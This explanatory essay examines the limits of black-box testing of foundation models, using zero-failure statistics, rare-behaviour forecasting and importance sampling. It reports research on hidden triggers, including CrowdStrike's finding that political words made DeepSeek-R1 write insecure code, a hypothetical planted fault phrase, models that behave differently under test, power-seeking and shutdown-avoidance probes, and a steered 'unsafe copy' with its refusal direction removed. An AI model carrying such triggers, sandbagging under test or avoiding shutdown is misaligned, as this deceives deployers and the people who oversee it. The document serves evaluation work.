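# What black-box behavioral testing cannot establish about a foundation model

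## What a deployer can see, and what a test of outputs can show

A foundation model is a large AI model that one organisation, the provider, trains on broad data and that others adapt to many uses. The provider either serves the model over the internet or publishes its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A deployer is a company that builds a product or service on a provider's model. Most people meet AI through deployers such as banks, social media platforms and news organisations, as Miriam Vogel of EqualAI observed in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. The deployer answers to its customers for the product, but the product relies mainly on a model that another firm made. Usually the only check the deployer can run itself is black-box testing, which means sending inputs to the model and judging only the outputs.

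Suppose an insurer wants an assistant to read claim files and recommend whether to pay, ask for more documents or pass the file to a human handler. It reaches a model through an API, which lets one company's software send requests to another's, and it can run 3,000 test prompts. That limit comes from the time needed to review the answers, not from the provider's fees. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's documentation page for a model it released in September 2026, lists a price of $10 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $50 per million of output. If each file runs to 10,000 tokens and each answer to 2,000, the fees for the whole test come to about $600. But someone who knows insurance has to judge every answer, which takes 500 hours at ten minutes each.

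The insurer queries a served system, which combines the model with the provider's filters, routing and hidden instructions. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes monitoring around GPT-6 Astra that looks for signs of misaligned behaviour during agent work and can stop a conversation for review. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* names two other Anthropic models as valid fallbacks on Amazon's cloud service for requests that Claude Fable 5.1 refuses. An answer, or the lack of one, may therefore come from something other than the model named in the contract.

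### Levels of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access by depth. Black-box access allows querying, grey-box access adds partial views of the internals or limited fine-tuning, and white-box access covers everything inside the model. They treat information about training separately. For a deployer, the levels are roughly as follows.

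| Access | What it adds for a tester | Customer of GPT-6 Astra | User of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Sending inputs and judging the answers | Yes | Yes |
| Token probabilities | How likely the model was to answer otherwise | No | Yes, if it runs the weights itself |
| Fine-tuning | Whether a little more training brings out hidden behaviour | No | Yes, on its own machines or through some hosts |
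| Weights and activations | Inspection of what happens between input and output | No | Yes, if it runs the weights itself |
| Training records | What the model learned from, and how | Only what the provider publishes | Usually only what the provider publishes |

Access to token probabilities can greatly reduce the number of queries a tester needs. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the served system then picks one. Suppose the assistant has to answer "pay" or "refer". A tester who sees only the answer "refer" would have to repeat the query many times to tell whether "pay" had a probability of 1 in 1,000 or 49 in 100, while one who sees the probabilities can read the figure from a single query. Charnock and colleagues give this as a main benefit of grey-box access, since evaluators can estimate the distribution of performance directly instead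 of sampling it.

Customers of closed models now often cannot see token probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for them whenever the model reasons before it answers, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot run with reasoning switched off. Some of the cheaper models can run without reasoning, but an insurer that tested one of those would be testing a different system from the one in its product. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the same request as "ignored" on Anthropic's endpoint for software written for OpenAI's API.

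OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning, which lets customers train a finished model further on their own examples. It stopped accepting new organisations on 7 May 2026, and remaining users will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. By contrast, access to fine-tuning is expanding for open-weight models. AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide* records that Amazon's model-hosting service added fine-tuning of open-weight models in February 2026, so a deployer can fine-tune one without owning any hardware.

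Developers disclose little about training data, whether or not they publish their models' weights. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose, puts the average at 40, down from 58 a year earlier, with training data among the topics on which companies are most opaque. The index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives the average as 41. The 2025 edition made several indicators stricter, so the fall does not reflect a change in conduct alone. Developers that publish weights scored higher as a group, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all scored in the bottom half. A company can download DeepSeek's full model and still not know what data it was trained on.

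A deployer can learn little from a model's weights without the means to inspect them, because they are a file of billions of unlabelled numbers. The insurer would need machines that can run the model, engineers who can record its activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer), and a method for interpreting those values. Charnock and colleagues list several such methods, including probes that look for an internal representation of lying or honesty, attacks that alter the model's internal state directly, and fine-tuning towards a goal of the tester's choosing. An insurer without specialist staff will test an open-weight model by sending prompts and reading answers, just as it would test a closed one. It does gain a copy that nobody else can change, and it can give that copy to a specialist.

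Authors use different names for the levels of access, which can mislead a deployer about how much access it has. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) gives an enterprise that deploys a third-party model as its typical case of grey-box access, because the enterprise holds its own logs, prompts and records of tool use. Those records can help the insurer reconstruct why a particular claim went wrong, but they contain nothing about the model's internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts custom fine-tuning, training data and documentation in another category, "outside-the-box" access. From here on, grey-box access means partial access to the model beyond its outputs, which the insurer does not have.

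Professional testers do not always have much better access than deployers. Axios reports that researchers who evaluate new models for dangerous abilities often get one rate-limited API endpoint, shared with other testers, and sometimes have days rather than weeks to use it.

### Finding a failure and finding none

Suppose that on one of the 3,000 prompts, the assistant recommends paying for a burst pipe under a policy that excludes water damage. The insurer now knows that the system, as it stood that day, could make this mistake, however many other prompts it answered correctly. The same prompt may not fail every time, because each token is chosen partly at random, and OpenAI does not let customers of GPT-6 Astra adjust the settings that control the amount of randomness. A tester should therefore keep the full record of a failure and not rely on being able to reproduce it.

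Now suppose that all 3,000 answers are right. The insurer has learned something about claim files like the ones it tried, but these are a small share of the possible files. A claim form with only twenty yes-or-no questions can be filled in 1,048,576 ways, so 3,000 tests cover less than 0.3 per cent of them, and free text adds many more possibilities. A sample can still estimate average accuracy, just as an opinion poll can estimate support without reaching every voter, but it has to resemble the files that will arrive in practice. Even then, it offers almost no protection against a failure that depends on one rare phrase, because if the tests do not include that phrase, a system with the failure will return the same 3,000 correct answers as a system that never fails.

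Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, put this into the language of statistics. Let *f* be the system, *S* a set of inputs, ℓ(*f*(*x*), *x*) the harm done by the answer to input *x*, and η the most harm the tester will accept. A worst-case requirement then reads

max over *x* in *S* of ℓ(*f*(*x*), *x*) ≤ η.

A tester can refute the requirement that no input in *S* causes harm above η by finding one input that does. To confirm it by testing alone, the tester would have to try every input in *S*. A requirement about a rate, however, concerns an average over the inputs that occur in use, which the tester can estimate from a random sample of those inputs.

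The auditor's starting presumption also matters. If the auditor presumes that a system complies, a test can reject that presumption but cannot confirm it at any level of statistical significance. Cen and Alur point to New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. Its rules call for enough data to make an audit "statistically significant" but don't specify the presumption under test. If the presumption is compliance, a clean result might come from a fair tool or from too little data, so the employer has a reason to release as little data as it can. Cen and Alur also describe the reverse approach, in which the auditor presumes non-compliance and the provider has to supply the evidence to overturn that presumption.

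The insurer would do well to adopt the reverse for its own purposes. If it presumes that the assistant mishandles more than one claim in a hundred, 3,000 clean results on representative files would overturn that presumption. But if it presumes that the assistant goes badly wrong on some claim file, only testing every file could overturn it.

### Four kinds of claim

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes an audit as weighing evidence against a specified claim. Much of the confusion about black-box tests comes from not specifying the claim, which lets people mistake good results on one question for an answer to another. Four kinds of claim need to be distinguished.

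The insurer will first want to know how often the system fails in this use, for example, whether it gives a wrong recommendation on fewer than one claim in 200. Output tests are a good way to find out, provided the test files resemble real ones and the graders can recognise a wrong recommendation.

A claim that a failure never occurs is harder to establish than a claim about how often it occurs. One leak would refute the claim "The assistant never reveals one claimant's medical details to another", but a test that finds no leaks doesn't prove it. Companies tend to infer claims like this from a low failure rate. That inference is invalid, and the error matters most where someone, such as a fraudster, could deliberately search for the rare input that causes a failure.

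A model may be able to do things it does not do in the product. If it forges a convincing repair invoice in a test, it has that ability. If it does not, it may lack the skill, but it is also possible that its training or the provider's hidden instructions led it to decline, that a filter blocked the request, or that the tester asked badly. Charnock and colleagues note that safeguards on a deployed system can hide the full extent of a model's abilities, and that black-box results depend on the tester's elicitation, the prompting or training that gets a model to show the most it can do. Hidden abilities matter to an insurer because a provider can change its filters, and a determined user may find a way past them.

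The last kind of claim concerns why the system behaves as it does. If the insurer sends the same file many times, changing only the claimant's postcode, and the recommendations shift, it has shown that the postcode affects the outcome, but not whether the cause lies in the training data, a hidden instruction or a pattern of reasoning that will appear elsewhere in another form. Without knowing the cause, the insurer cannot predict much about files unlike those it tried, or tell whether a repair has removed the fault or only changed where it appears.

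### Why outputs are the place to start

Output testing is still valuable despite these limits. The insurer can run it for a few hundred dollars in fees plus its reviewers' time, without any theory of what goes on inside the model. For example, on September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two models it had released three days earlier, understood images. It recommended that customers who send images rerun their evaluations. An insurer that had tried the assistant on photographs of dented cars could have noticed the poor results without knowing anything about image encoding.

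The same episode shows how quickly a test result can become outdated. OpenAI also offers a model name, chat-latest, and regularly changes the model behind it, most recently on 7 October and 24 November 2026. Unlike most other forms of inspection, tests take little enough effort to repeat after each change.

Cen and Alur use advantages of this kind to argue that auditors should have at least black-box access to the trained model. They compare four things an auditor might see: the training data, the training procedure, the model's structure without its weights, and the trained model. Each can expose problems. Around 2017, for instance, Facebook's ranking procedure weighted emotional reactions five times as heavily as likes, and reviewing that choice early might have led the company to reconsider it. But the same data, procedure or structure can produce many models that differ in accuracy, fairness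 and robustness, so only access to the trained model gives evidence about the particular system people will use. Black-box access is the weakest form of such access, like crash-testing a car without being allowed to take it apart.

Cen and Alur also give practical reasons for black-box audits. Querying a model exposes few trade secrets. It works before release and on situations that have not yet arisen, and a standard test can be reused from one model to the next. An AI system is also easier to audit this way than a human institution. A firm's recruiters, if asked to grade sample applications, could misreport how they would normally choose, whereas an auditor can query a model as often as needed. Cen and Alur call the results of black-box audits "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice. That is too strong, and it is hard to reconcile with their own list of open problems,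 which includes ensuring that audit evidence reflects how the system behaves once deployed. A provider can serve testers something different from what it serves the public, and a model may respond to signs of a test.

Cen and Alur argue for black-box access as a minimum and state plainly that it is not enough for every purpose. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes that insufficiency its main thesis. For Cen and Alur, the access an audit needs depends on what it has to establish. The New York hiring law concerns rates of selection in different groups, and they see no clear need for anything beyond queries once the auditor knows which applicants the tool will face. An audit of whether a model has truly "unlearned" a piece of data may need more. The insurer's question about its rate of wrong recommendations resembles the New York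 case, so it is the claim that 3,000 prompts can do most to test.

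## Three thousand test prompts without a failure

Suppose the insurer's reviewers have read all 3,000 answers and found no wrong recommendation. To work out how often the assistant could still go wrong, let *p* be the share of claim files on which it errs, and assume for now that the test files are a random sample of the files that will arrive in use. The assistant gets one file right with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* files in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it erred on one file in 100, the probability of 3,000 correct answers would be below one in a trillion. If it erred on one in 1,000, the probability would be 5 per cent, and on one in 10,000 it would be 74 per cent.

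By convention, testers rule out any failure rate that would have produced a clean result less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate that remains is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. It solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the same formula for a small medical trial in which none of *n* independent patients suffers a particular side effect. The bound is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. Doctors call this approximation the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who read of an operation with no reported complications, if *n* is above 30. The medical literature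 has discussed the rule since 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and drug regulators expect companies to use it for side effects that no trial participant has suffered.

| Clean results | Exact upper bound | Shortcut 3/*n* | Wrong recommendations still possible in a million claims | Review time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | about 29,500 | 17 hours |
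| 300 | 0.994% | 1% | about 9,940 | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% | about 1,000 | 500 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.00999% | 0.01% | about 100 | 5,000 hours |

The insurer wanted to know whether the assistant errs on fewer than one claim in 200. Showing that takes 598 clean results, so 3,000 are more than enough. But 3,000 clean results are still consistent with a failure rate of about one in 1,000, or about 1,000 failures in a million claims. To support a rate below one in a million, the insurer would need about 3 million clean results. That would cost $600,000 in provider fees and take reviewers 500,000 hours, a year's work for nearly 280 people.

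The true failure rate may be far below the upper bound. The test can barely distinguish between low rates, since a system that fails once in 10,000 files passes all 3,000 tests 74 per cent of the time and one that fails once in a million passes them 99.7 per cent of the time. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a cautious upper bound can backfire when it is reused in a further calculation. If a wrong payment costs $20,000 on average, an insurer that treated one in 1,000 as its expected error rate would set aside $20 million for a million claims, perhaps a hundred times too much. The insurer would also rank a supplier that had run 30,000 clean tests as ten times safer than one that had run 3,000, although neither system had ever failed.

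To predict future failures, the insurer needs a starting belief about the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, consider an observer who starts in what they call "complete ignorance". After *t*₀ hours without a failure, this observer should assign a probability of *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) to another *t* hours without one. If we count claims instead of hours, the insurer has an even chance of getting through the next 3,000 without an error and a 0.3 per cent chance of getting through the next million.

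### What weakens the bound

The formula applies to independent tests. Suppose the insurer had produced its 3,000 answers by running each of 600 claim files five times. If a file's wording makes the assistant misread a policy exclusion, the assistant will probably misread it on all five runs, so the last four add little information. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per file and ρ measures how closely the runs on one file agree. The 3,000 answers count as 3,000 tests if ρ = 0, 1,000 if ρ = 0.5, and 600 if ρ = 1. When no answer has failed, the insurer can't estimate ρ from the results because they don't vary, so it should assume ρ = 1 and count only 600 tests. This raises the bound from one failure in 1,000 to one in 200.

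The same problem is harder to notice when someone writes the test files from templates. If 3,000 files come from 40 templates with different names and amounts, they may provide little more evidence than 40 tests, and 40 tests without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 7 per cent. The insurer should therefore spend its review hours on different files where it can. Repeated runs are useful for measuring how likely the system is to fail on one file.

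The bound also assumes that the reviewers notice every failure. If they catch only a fraction *s* of the wrong recommendations, a clean result limits only the rate of noticed failures, so the insurer has to divide the bound by *s*. Missing 10 per cent of failures raises the bound from about 1,000 to about 1,110 in a million, and missing half raises it to about 2,000. With the 600 repeated files also taken into account, a 10 per cent miss rate gives a bound of about 5,500 in a million.

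These corrections are small as long as reviewers miss errors at random. If no reviewer knows that a certain policy excludes subsidence, they will miss every mistake of that kind, and the test will put no limit on how often the model makes them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a medical study that reports no side effects to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for them. The insurer can check its reviewers by slipping in answers it knows are wrong. If they catch all 100 of 100 such answers, then by the rule of three they may still be missing up to 3 per cent of similar errors.

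An unrepresentative test is a more serious problem than either of these. Suppose the insurer drew its test files from a dry summer with no floods, that floods make up 5 per cent of claims over a full year, and that the assistant mishandles one flood claim in ten. The assistant could pass the test without a failure and still give 5,000 wrong recommendations in a million claims, five times the supposed maximum. No correction factor would fix this, because the bound applies only to the kinds of claim in the test. Even with floods in the right proportion, the 3,000 files would include only 150 flood claims, and 150 correct results would not rule out a failure rate of 2 per cent on such claims.

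Small differences in wording can also change how a model responds. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the models under test. In one case, the estimated probability that Phi-4, a small open-weight model, would give a harmful answer rose from less than one in a million to 0.19 under the worst rewording. Those requests are very different from insurance claims, but the result is a reason to test on claims as customers wrote them, with their misspellings and digressions, because a tidied copy may get a different answer.

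One wrong recommendation in 3,000 raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6 in 1,000. If the insurer then rewrites its instructions to the model and the file that failed now passes, it still cannot claim 3,000 clean results. Littlewood and Strigini explain that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse the system becomes. The only way they see to gain confidence in the repair is to run the repaired system for a long time without trouble. The insurer's count of clean results therefore starts again from zero whenever it changes the instructions or the provider changes the model.

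### The same limit in safety-critical software

Engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall that the immediate prompt for their 1993 paper was a requirement that some safety-critical software have a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour. They calculate that an observer with no other evidence would need to see a billion hours of failure-free operation to have an even chance of seeing another billion. They stress that better statistics would not help, because there is too little evidence. An observer who wants to show a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, must already believe in the million-hour figure before testing.

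Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They treated software as a black box that fails on each input with probability *p*, so the chance of at least one failure in *n* inputs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the same calculation as the insurer's. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, they calculated that testers running a single copy would wait an average of 1,141,550 years to see one failure. Running 10,000 copies side by side would still take an average of 114 years.

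Butler and Finelli allowed for an exception that partly applies to the insurer. If a system rarely receives inputs in use but can process them quickly in a test, testers can cover the equivalent of centuries of use. In their example, a system that gets one input a month and needs a tenth of a second to handle it would take only 16 days to test. The insurer can likewise run a year of claims quickly by sending the model many queries at once. But Butler and Finelli add that someone must also decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes much longer than producing it. An automated judge would reduce the insurer's 500,000 hours of review, but its miss rate would be hard to measure.

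Littlewood and Strigini also explain why software engineers cannot make up for a shortage of evidence the way mechanical engineers do. A bridge that holds a heavier load than it will ever carry in use can be trusted with ordinary traffic, because its behaviour changes smoothly with load. Digital systems lack this continuity and fail on particular, unobvious combinations of inputs, so success on one input, however difficult, does not guarantee success on similar inputs.

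Regulators responded in different ways. The civil aircraft guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini quote left out numerical targets for software errors, since no available method could confirm that software met them. Under guidelines for the British nuclear industry, designers were never to assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software, however good it seemed, and so were to add separate safety mechanisms. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, an international safety standard, still recognised how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability by statistical testing.

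The nuclear approach suits the insurer better than a search for 3 million clean results. If a human handler has to approve every payment above a certain amount, the assistant can be wrong once in 1,000 claims without ruining anyone. The handlers' decisions also test the assistant on real claims, as long as each handler decides before seeing its recommendation. A handler who sees the recommendation first may simply accept it, which would make the assistant look more accurate than it is. If the handlers were right and the system did not change in the meantime, 30,000 agreements would lower the upper bound on its error rate to one in 10,000.

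### Forecasting from near misses

A model can answer two prompts correctly even though it was much more likely to get one wrong than the other. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, try to use these hidden differences to predict failures that have not yet happened.

Their starting point is what they call the elicitation probability of a query, which is the share of the model's possible answers to it that show the unwanted behaviour, weighted by how likely the model is to give them. They measure it for each test query and convert it to a score

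ψ = −log(−log *p*),

where *p* is now the elicitation probability of a single query. The conversion spreads out values that would otherwise bunch up near zero. A probability of one in a million becomes −2.6, one in 1,000 becomes −1.9, and one half becomes 0.4.

The next step is to rank the queries by score. With 1,000 test queries, the highest score is the level that about one query in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth highest is the level that about one in 100 reaches. Let *Q*(*n*) be the score that one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line:

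log(1/*n*) = *a* · *Q*(*n*) + *b*, so that *Q*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*.

(The paper prints the second equation with a minus sign before *b*, but the first equation requires a plus.) They fit the line to the ten highest scores to find *a* and *b*, extend it to the number of queries expected in use, and convert the resulting score back to a probability with *p* = exp(−exp(−*Q*)). Under this linear fit, each tenfold increase in the number of queries should raise the worst score by the same amount.

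Suppose that one in 100 of the insurer's files has at least a one-in-a-million chance of a wrong answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-1,000 chance. On a straight line through those two points, one file in 10,000 would have at least a 3 per cent chance, and one in 100,000 at least an 18 per cent chance. The forecast would then be that the insurer will meet files on which the assistant often fails, even though all the test answers may have been correct.

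The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three known distributions. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail gives the straight line. They do not prove that elicitation probabilities behave this way, but argue for it by analogy with the regular improvement of language models as training grows. The case for the method therefore depends mainly on how accurate its forecasts turn out to be.

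#### How well the forecasts worked

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with every query meant to draw out a particular piece of harmful information. For each query, they measured the probability that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two corresponding base models would produce one fixed sentence containing that information. They then used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and compared the forecast with the measured value.

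The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 per cent of the time. It was too low 34 per cent of the time, which is the dangerous kind of error because it falsely reassures the tester. The baseline method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was too low 72 per cent of the time. Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of queries above a chosen probability and the chance of at least one harmful answer in use. They measured accuracy by the average log error, where 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten and 2 by a factor of 100.

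| What they forecast | Average log error, line through the top ten | Average log error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in use | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of about 50, even though 72 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten. This is probably because the other forecasts were very far off. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28 per cent must have missed by at least three and a half orders of magnitude on average. Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the error from 2.2 to 1.3 for forecasts covering 10,000 queries. But a tester who sees only one forecast cannot tell whether it is one of the accurate ones.

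Another experiment was closer to a deployer's situation. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company uses to turn a general model into a product such as a sales or medical assistant. They asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Jones and colleagues caution that answers to artificial multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does on open-ended tasks.

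#### What the forecasts assume

Like the simple bound, the method requires test queries from the same distribution as those the model will receive in use. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the two distributions differ, and they point out that attackers adapt their queries to the model. Their forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many queries as the test, because measuring the actual results at a larger scale would have cost too much. They expect the line to continue to billions of queries but have not checked.

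The insurer would have trouble even measuring the scores. In most cases, Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of a fixed sentence from the model's token probabilities, in one pass per query. Customers of GPT-6 Astra don't get token probabilities, and even if they did, a wrong recommendation can be worded in countless ways. The insurer could instead sample many answers to each query and count the bad ones. Jones and colleagues did this in a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 100 answers per query, and 500 for topics where too few queries had produced any harmful answer. Their forecasts of whether the highest probability would exceed one half were correct 75 per cent of the time.

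At 100 answers per file, the insurer's budget of 3,000 answers would cover just 30 files, and the ten highest scores would be a third of the sample, too large a share to represent its extreme tail. Testing all 3,000 files would take 300,000 answers, $60,000 in fees and 50,000 hours of human review. Even then, a file with a one-in-10,000 chance of failure would show no failure in 100 answers 99 per cent of the time, and a count of zero gives no usable score. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on queries that are unlikely to rank near the top, which would save some of the money and review time.

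The most serious assumption for a deployer is that the tail is smooth, so that near misses predict serious failures. Suppose the assistant approves any claim that contains a certain phrase, either because of an accident of training or because somebody planted the fault. If the phrase occurs in one genuine file in 100,000, there is a 97 per cent chance that none of the 3,000 test files contains it. The ten highest scores, the fitted line and the forecast would then be the same as for a system without the fault. Littlewood and Strigini described this lack of continuity in 1993.

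The simple upper bound still holds in this example, because it assumes nothing about how failures are spread across files. The phrase would cause about ten wrong payments in a million claims, far below the 1,000 that the bound allows. The bound stops applying when a fraudster discovers the phrase and writes it into every claim he files, because the mix of claims then differs from the one tested. The insurer now needs to know how the model handles the worst possible input, and there are formal limits on what any set of queries can show about that.

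### Sampling from an unsafe copy

A model that gives a safe answer to a harmful request once may still give a harmful one if asked many times. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. For each request, they first took the single answer produced by choosing the most likely token at every step, then sampled 10,000 random answers. Llama-3.1-8B's single answer was harmful for 1.6 per cent of the requests, but at least one of its 10,000 sampled answers was harmful for 74 per cent. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1 per cent to 27 per cent, and for Qwen2.5-7B it rose from 1.6 per cent, the same as Llama-3.1-8B, to 64 per cent.

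Ten thousand answers per request is too many for routine use, so they turned to importance sampling, an established technique for estimating rare events. The idea is to draw answers from a different model that fails often, and then correct for the difference. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the original model gives answer *x*, let *q*(*x*) be the probability that the unsafe model gives it, and let *h*(*x*) be 1 if a judge finds the answer harmful and 0 if not. With *k* answers drawn from the unsafe model, the estimate for the original is

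(1/*k*) Σ *h*(*xᵢ*) · *p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*).

Each harmful answer is weighted by the original model's probability of giving it divided by the unsafe model's probability of giving it. Suppose the original gives one particular harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the unsafe model gives it half the time. Each occurrence then has a weight of 1/5,000. Among 500 answers from the unsafe model, about 250 will be harmful, so their weights add up to about 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives an estimate of one in 10,000 for the original model. A tester who sampled 500 answers from the original model instead would most likely have seen no harmful answers.

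Angell and colleagues built the unsafe model by changing the original model's activations as it ran. They averaged its activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones, then used the difference between the two averages to find a direction associated with refusal. Partly removing that direction makes the model refuse less often. A stronger change yields more harmful answers, but it also makes the two models less alike, and then a few answers with huge weights can dominate the estimate. The researchers therefore blended the unsafe model with the original, or switched back to the original after the first few tokens, and chose the settings automatically on a tenth of the requests.

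The method's estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in answers to innocent questions, and it helped most where these were rare. However, Angell and colleagues could check their estimates against only 10,000 brute-force samples. Some of the estimated probabilities, down to five in a trillion for one request, are far too small for that many samples to confirm.

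Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict risk on new requests. If *F*(τ) is the share of test requests whose estimated risk is at most τ, the chance that at least one of *n* new requests exceeds τ is 1 − *F*(τ)ⁿ. They tried this on the 7,725 rewordings, using 30 per cent as the test set and the rest as the new requests, and the predictions were reliable. This was a fairly easy trial, because a random split puts rewordings of almost every request in both sets. The formula also doesn't extrapolate, so it gives a zero chance that any new request will exceed the highest estimated risk in the test set. But Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, which would then be based on a measure of harmful answers in general instead of the fixed sentences.

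The method still needs a good judge. Angell and colleagues used language models to grade the answers, and they acknowledge that such judges make mistakes and could miss harm produced by a sufficiently capable misaligned system. The unsafe copy must also be prone to the specific failure being tested for. A copy with weakened refusals will readily give answers that the original would have refused to give, but it may be no more likely than the original to misread a policy exclusion. If the copy never produces the failure in question, the estimate will be zero, with no sign that anything was missed.

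The insurer's main obstacle is access to the model's weights, which the method requires both to build the unsafe copy and to compute the two probabilities. Angell and colleagues tested the method only on models that answer a single message without reasoning first. They describe how to extend it to reasoning models and longer conversations but have not tried this. An insurer that runs an open-weight model could have a specialist attempt the method with a copy steered towards wrong recommendations. For GPT-6 Astra, the insurer would have to send its claim files to OpenAI and ask it to run the estimate.

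## DeepSeek-R1 and the words that changed its code

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, reports that certain words in a prompt can make DeepSeek-R1 write less secure code, even if they have nothing to do with the programming task. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released the widely used model with open weights in January 2025. CrowdStrike found the effect through black-box testing alone.

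CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, including databases, web development and cryptography. For each task, it changed only the system prompt. The basic version told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. Other versions added a client ("for a financial institution"), a place or group ("based in Tibet", "run by Uyghurs"), or both. There were 121 versions in all. The published list fits 12 kinds of client combined with 9 places or groups (each count includes "none"), plus 13 particular organisations. Because answers vary from run to run, CrowdStrike sent each combination of task and system prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model.

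Another language model judged the answers on a scale from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check the judge, a person graded 85 randomly chosen answers on the same scale. The judge identified vulnerable code with 91 per cent accuracy.

R1 produced vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time when nothing was added to the system prompt. When told that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, it did so 27.2 per cent of the time. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 per cent, but the increase is 43 per cent. It also found that R1's code was significantly less secure when the prompt mentioned the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, while Western models almost always complied.

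In its post, CrowdStrike describes the 19 per cent as "vulnerable" code and the 27.2 per cent as code with "severe vulnerabilities", without saying which scores count as either. It compares the two figures directly, so it probably used one threshold for both. If the 27.2 per cent covers only severe flaws and the 19 per cent covers all flaws, the true increase is larger than reported.

In one of CrowdStrike's examples, R1 wrote secure PHP code to handle PayPal transactions when the prompt named no client. When the prompt said the client was a financial institution based in Tibet, R1 wrote secret values directly into the code, handled user data insecurely and produced invalid PHP, though its answer described the code as following "PayPal's best practices". A pair like this proves little by itself. If R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time whatever the client, about 15 per cent of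 such pairs would still have a secure answer without the added words and a vulnerable one with them.

In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete web application, using a prompt with several suspected trigger words, including a reference to Uyghurs. The application worked, but anyone could open its administration panel because R1 had left out authentication. When CrowdStrike repeated the request, every application had severe flaws, and 35 per cent stored passwords with weak protection or none. Applications for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

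### How strong the evidence is

CrowdStrike says several additions had statistically significant effects but publishes no *p*-values. A *p*-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the added words made no difference. Readers can estimate it from the published figures. Each configuration has 50 × 5 = 250 answers, so 27.2 per cent is 68 vulnerable answers and 19 per cent is 47 or 48. If the answers are independent, *p* is about 0.03.

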